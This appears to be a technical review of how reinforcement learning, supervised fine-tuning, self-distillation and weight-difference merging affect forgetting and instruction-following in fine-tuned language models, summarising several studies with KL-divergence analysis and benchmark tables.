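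Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. The model writes several headlines, for example, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If the program checks only the first word, every headline with the right first word gets full marks, so training doesn't push the model to change the rest of its wording. The model also can't change much in one step, because it rarely produces answers very different from its usual ones, and training can only reinforce answers it produces. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt, makes those that score above the group's average more probable and makes the rest less probable.

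### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

KL divergence measures how far training has moved a model's predictions. With $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\pi$ for the trained one, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)},$$

averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model abandons answers that the starting model favored. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

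Suppose a network that is shown a picture of a 4 has to name any even digit. Before training, it gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. After training, one version gives each even digit 19.8%, while another gives 95% to "0" and 1% to each of the other even digits. Both versions are right 99% of the time, but the first has moved only 0.14 nats from the starting network, compared with 2.01 nats for the second.

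Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this distance largely determines how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use (choosing the right software call for a request), using reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with dozens of settings for each. They then tested the models on six general benchmarks, including IFEval. With reinforcement learning, the general scores stayed almost level as the model improved at the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot substantially as it improved, most of all in maths. A robot model that learned to pick up a can showed the same contrast in how well it kept its older skill of opening and closing drawers. This agrees with the finding in *Simple Recipe Works* that robot models keep their untrained abilities through a whole stream of reinforcement learning.

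The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to supervised fine-tuning, because the lowest learning rate it was given on the language models was 0.00001. In their experiments on new documents, Padmanabhan and colleagues tried rates up to twice that, and the lower ones gave a good compromise between learning and forgetting.

To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a very small network to recognize digits and items of clothing. They then trained it further on digit parity alone, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The supervised runs used arbitrary labels, such as "0" for every even digit. Across roughly 500 runs per method, a single curve relating KL divergence to forgetting fitted both methods and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$). Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34%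 to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

Heavier training could make a network both change more and forget more, which would produce a correlation between the two. The researchers therefore also calculated which labels would make the network fully correct while changing it as little as possible, and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Only the labels had changed, so this is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning isn't harmful in itself, at least in a network this small.

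They also prove, under idealized conditions, that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds the closest solution. If a model's answers are right with probability $p$, the closest distribution that is always right keeps the right answers, drops the wrong ones and rescales. Its distance from the model is $-\log p$. For a model that succeeds half the time this is 0.69 nats, but for one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts it is 4.6. Reinforcement learning should therefore be gentle mainly on tasks that the model can already partly do. (The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment.)

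### The same comparison on larger models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models trained on one of three tasks: prompts with checkable constraints like those in IFEval, MMLU questions, and puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. For supervised fine-tuning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the answers, and the researchers kept only correct ones. The table shows how many points each model gained on its task and lost on average on the other tests, which included maths and safety:

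| Model and task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, constraints | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, constraints | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

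GRPO did almost no damage except to Llama in the first row. Supervised fine-tuning taught the constraints better but caused much larger losses elsewhere.

AlpacaEval is a test closer to everyday instruction-following, in which a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary chat requests with GPT-4's. Llama won 41.6% of comparisons before training on the puzzles, 42.0% after training with GRPO, and 0.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen won 36.5% before training, 34.6% after GRPO, and 0.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning had probably started to treat every request as a puzzle, because answers that were merely duller would still win sometimes.

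### Why fresh answers matter

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, and Chen and colleagues tested them separately. Removing the penalty that developers often add for diverging from the starting model changed little in most cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, also forgot little, although they often learned less. In *RL's Razor*, reinforcing correct answers without discouraging wrong ones preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. The remaining difference is that GRPO trains the model on its own current answers.

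Training on answers that the model wrote before training began did not prevent forgetting. In one method, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the correct ones for supervised fine-tuning. According to the proof in *RL's Razor*, these are samples from the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model. Yet after training on MMLU this way, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tests, compared with 0.3 with GRPO. It also moved further from the starting model, with an estimated divergence of 39.3 compared with 4.1 for GRPO. A likely reason is that repeated training on a few fixed answers makes those exact answers much more probable.

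When Qwen models were trained on new answers they wrote at the start of each pass through the data, they matched the new-task accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than full reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step, but it still requires a way to identify the correct answers.

KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in these experiments than in *RL's Razor*, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. This may be partly because divergences are hard to compare between tasks. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14 points with a divergence of 3.0 on MMLU, but less than 1 point with a divergence of 34.9 on the puzzles. Divergence was also an unreliable predictor within a task. The researchers compared training on the model's own fixed answers with training on the 70-billion-parameter model's, using three tasks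 and two small models. In four of these six comparisons, the version with the higher divergence forgot less. Divergence separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning very well, but it is a poor predictor of which of two supervised runs will cause more forgetting.

Even reinforcement learning caused forgetting when the new task was far from what the model could do. Chen and colleagues simulated this with a model made of two bell curves, one for old abilities and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve to its target and left the first almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning drew probability away from the first. As the researchers moved the target further away, reinforcement learning began to damage the first curve too, which is what we would expect from the $-\log p$ formula.

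### Learning from a demonstration

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, but many datasets contain only good examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train on-policy from such examples by using the model as its own teacher.

Suppose the data contain a chemistry question $x$ and a worked solution $c$. The model, as the student, first answers the question without seeing the solution. A second copy, the teacher, has both the question and the solution in its prompt, along with a request to answer in its own words. The teacher doesn't write anything during training. It goes through the student's answer token by token and assigns probabilities to what could come next at each point. Where the student took a wrong turn, the teacher will usually prefer another token because it has seen the solution. Training then moves the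 student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi$ the teacher. (In practice, the opposite direction worked better.) The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. A teacher that never changed taught less, and one that was always identical to the student made training unstable.

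The method can limit forgetting only if the demonstration in the prompt doesn't change the teacher too much. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples without the demonstration and all of them with it. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned with supervision on the same demonstrations. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the student's target is still the teacher's full distribution, which it calls a "maximum-plasticity choice", and proposes a target that uses a set amount of the teacher's information.

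Shenfeld and colleagues trained the same model on tool use, chemistry and medical questions in sequence. The model kept its performance on earlier tasks when trained with self-distillation, but quickly lost it with supervised fine-tuning. A theoretical analysis, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), finds little difference between the two methods when a model learns only one task. But in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation also taught single tasks better, by 4 points on chemistry with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 7 with 14 billion parameters. With 3 billion parameters it did worse than supervised fine-tuning, probably because a small model makes poor use of the demonstration.

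Earlier IFEval studies found that models gave shorter answers after training on brief responses, and self-distillation also avoided much of this shortening. Supervised fine-tuning on medical answers without reasoning cut the average response of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation cut the average response only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

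Training with this method took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher that had been given a text, even though they had none themselves. The researchers also had trouble teaching a model that didn't write out its reasoning to do so. The student starts with its own way of answering, which helps protect it against forgetting but makes large changes of style hard to teach.

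### Does self-distillation protect instruction-following?

An October 2026 study, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gives IFEval scores separately. It compares supervised fine-tuning with the method just described and with its own variant, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD). In GCD the student doesn't write an answer. Both copies go through the dataset's answer, and the student learns the teacher's probabilities for each token instead of treating the given token as the only right one. The new task is either tool use or questions about recent news, and each model trains on one task. Each cell shows the new-task score, then IFEval:

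| Task and model | Before | Supervised | Self-distillation | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0, 53.3 | 60.8, 40.3 | 55.7, 41.2 | 66.3, 38.5 |
| Tools, Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1, 41.1 | 62.9, 29.2 | 60.8, 33.4 | 71.1, 25.7 |
| Tools, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6, 54.0 | 66.0, 46.1 | 35.1, 53.6 | 67.0, 47.8 |
| Tools, Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7, 40.8 | 62.9, 33.1 | 63.9, 17.1 | 65.0, 32.2 |
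| News, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5, 53.3 | 36.8, 43.4 | 10.3, 35.1 | 38.0, 44.5 |
| News, Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0, 41.1 | 35.5, 27.3 | 7.8, 23.0 | 38.8, 25.0 |
| News, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.3, 54.0 | 48.3, 47.8 | 5.8, 50.1 | 45.8, 50.6 |

Across the seven rows, IFEval scores fell by an average of 10.1 points with supervised fine-tuning, 12.0 with self-distillation and 10.5 with GCD. Self-distillation preserved instruction-following well only in the two Llama rows, but in one the model learned almost no news, and in the other it became worse at using tools.

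An average over several tests can hide a loss of instruction-following. After training on news, Qwen2.5-3B had a higher general average with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning (59.7 against 57.4), even though its IFEval score was 8 points lower. A much higher score on a test of truthfulness made up the difference. *RL's Razor* and the original self-distillation study both measure forgetting by averaging six tests, including IFEval, so a good average in either paper doesn't establish that the model still follows instructions as well as it did before training.

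The October study is an imperfect test of self-distillation, though. It used the same learning rate for all three methods on a given model and task, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues tuned the rate for each method. Two of the four models had no instruction tuning, and another has 3 billion parameters, the size at which self-distillation had already done poorly.

The two studies also got different results when teaching new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters from 2025, and it answered 89% of questions fully correctly with self-distillation and 80% with supervised fine-tuning. In the October study, self-distillation never scored above 11% on news. The student's first answers about unfamiliar events are mostly wrong, and the teacher can offer little help in continuing a wrong answer. The disaster experiment reduced this problem by giving the teacher the source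 article as well as the answer. The model scored 75% when the teacher had only the article, and lower when it had only the answer.

In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (May 2026), the model follows each wrong answer by writing an explanation of what went wrong and adding general lessons to a list. The explanation and the list both go into the teacher's prompt. IFEval scores rose slightly after training on two of the tasks, programming in a small language and simulating bouncing objects, and fell by 2 points after the third, labelling financial reports. These appear to be three separate runs from the same starting model, so they don't show whether losses would add up over a stream of tasks.

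The first of these results is encouraging because the model went from solving 0.4% of the programming problems to 35.8% without measurable loss on IFEval. But the low learning rate may explain some of this stability. It was 0.000001, a fiftieth of the rate for the two smaller models in the October study.

### Reinforcement learning over a longer stream

Most of the evidence for reinforcement learning comes from training on one task. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on sequences of up to 20 tasks. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model for images and text, to name what was in a picture. Every stage introduced new categories, with only five pictures of each category.

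On a stream of ten tasks from the ImageNet-R dataset, accuracy on earlier tasks fell from its peak by an average of 39.8 points with supervised fine-tuning and 20.0 points with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On a stream of bird species, the losses were 71.3 and 45.5 points. Reinforcement learning reduced forgetting, but the remaining losses were still severe. Small changes to the model can add up across stages, because each stage keeps the model close to the previous version and not to the original.

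The forgetting nearly disappeared when the categories stayed the same and only the picture style changed, for example from photographs to drawings. On one such stream, scores fell by 1.3 points with supervised fine-tuning and 0.3 with GRPO. Changing the set of possible answers therefore seems to be far more harmful than changing the inputs. Yin and colleagues suspected the same of classification in their early task-stream experiments.

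Lou and colleagues also found that correct answers to the same question could differ greatly in how far they had drifted from the previous stage's model, a difference that GRPO does not account for. The model forgot less when they rewarded only the correct answers with low drift, and more when they rewarded only those with high drift. Because they changed the drift directly, this is stronger evidence that drift causes forgetting than a correlation between the two would be.

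Their method adds a bonus for staying close to the earlier model:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,e^{-20D},$$

where $D$ is the answer's drift, averaged over its tokens. If two answers are both correct and worth 1 point, one with a drift of 0.01 gets 1.41 in total and one with a drift of 0.1 gets 1.07. Together with a change that steadies the scale of updates between tasks, this cut the loss on ImageNet-R from 20.0 points to 4.7 and on birds from 45.5 to 19.1. The usual penalty on divergence, which applies to the loss as a whole, helped only modestly. The study measures how well the model names things, so it leaves open what happened to its ability to follow other instructions.

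### Restoring instruction-following with a weight difference

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, avoid training the chat model at all. Many developers release both a pre-trained base model and an instruction-tuned version of it. Subtracting the weights of the first from those of the second isolates what instruction tuning changed. A developer can train the base model on new documents and then add this difference:

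$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base, updated}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

This works if the two changes to the weights are small enough not to interfere much with each other. Jindal and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B with up to a billion tokens of recent news articles. These are the results for the full billion:

| Test | Original chat model | Chat model trained on news | Updated base plus difference |
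|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all constraints met | 35.3 | 22.6 | 37.5 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| School maths | 75.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| School maths, strict format | 75.0 | 55.4 | 49.5 |

Training the chat model directly lowered its IFEval score by more than a third. The combined model scored slightly higher than the original, without any further instruction tuning. However, adding the difference didn't restore everything. The last two rows score the same maths problems, but the strict score also requires the expected answer format. The combined model solved almost as many problems as the original, but it often wrote the answer in a different form. The study didn't test what the models knew about the news articles, so it isn't clear how much of the new knowledge survived.

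The method adds the difference to an updated base model, so it doesn't repair a chat model that has already forgotten how to follow instructions. It is also better suited to training on raw documents than on a stream of instruction-formatted tasks. Zhang and colleagues warned that a base model may struggle to learn tasks from their instructions. If the base model learned to answer everything with a class label, adding the difference might not correct that.

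### What each method offers and requires

None of these methods needs examples from earlier tasks, which is their main practical advantage over replay. They differ in what else they need:

| Method | New task | Old tasks and abilities | Instruction-following | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Can teach unfamiliar facts | Often large losses | Large losses on IFEval and in judged comparisons | Good answers |
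| Reinforcement learning | Strong if the model sometimes succeeds already | Small losses after one task, large ones over some image streams | Judged win rates almost unchanged after one task | A reward |
| Supervised fine-tuning on regenerated answers | About as good as with given answers | Little or no loss after one task | No separate result after other tasks | A way to identify correct answers |
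| Self-distillation | Good in one study, weak on news in another | Kept three tasks learned in sequence | IFEval ranges from a small gain to a loss of 24 points | Demonstrations and a capable model |
| Adding a weight difference | Not tested on the new documents | General knowledge kept | IFEval restored, answer format only partly | Base and chat versions of the model |

A reward is easier to define for instruction-following than for many other abilities, because a program can check constraints like those in IFEval. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GRPO on prompts with such constraints raised the models' scores for meeting them by 17 to 18 points and lowered their scores elsewhere by at most 3.4 points. A developer could therefore add a short stage of GRPO after training on new tasks. The reward would also have to cover the quality of the answer, which such a program doesn't check.
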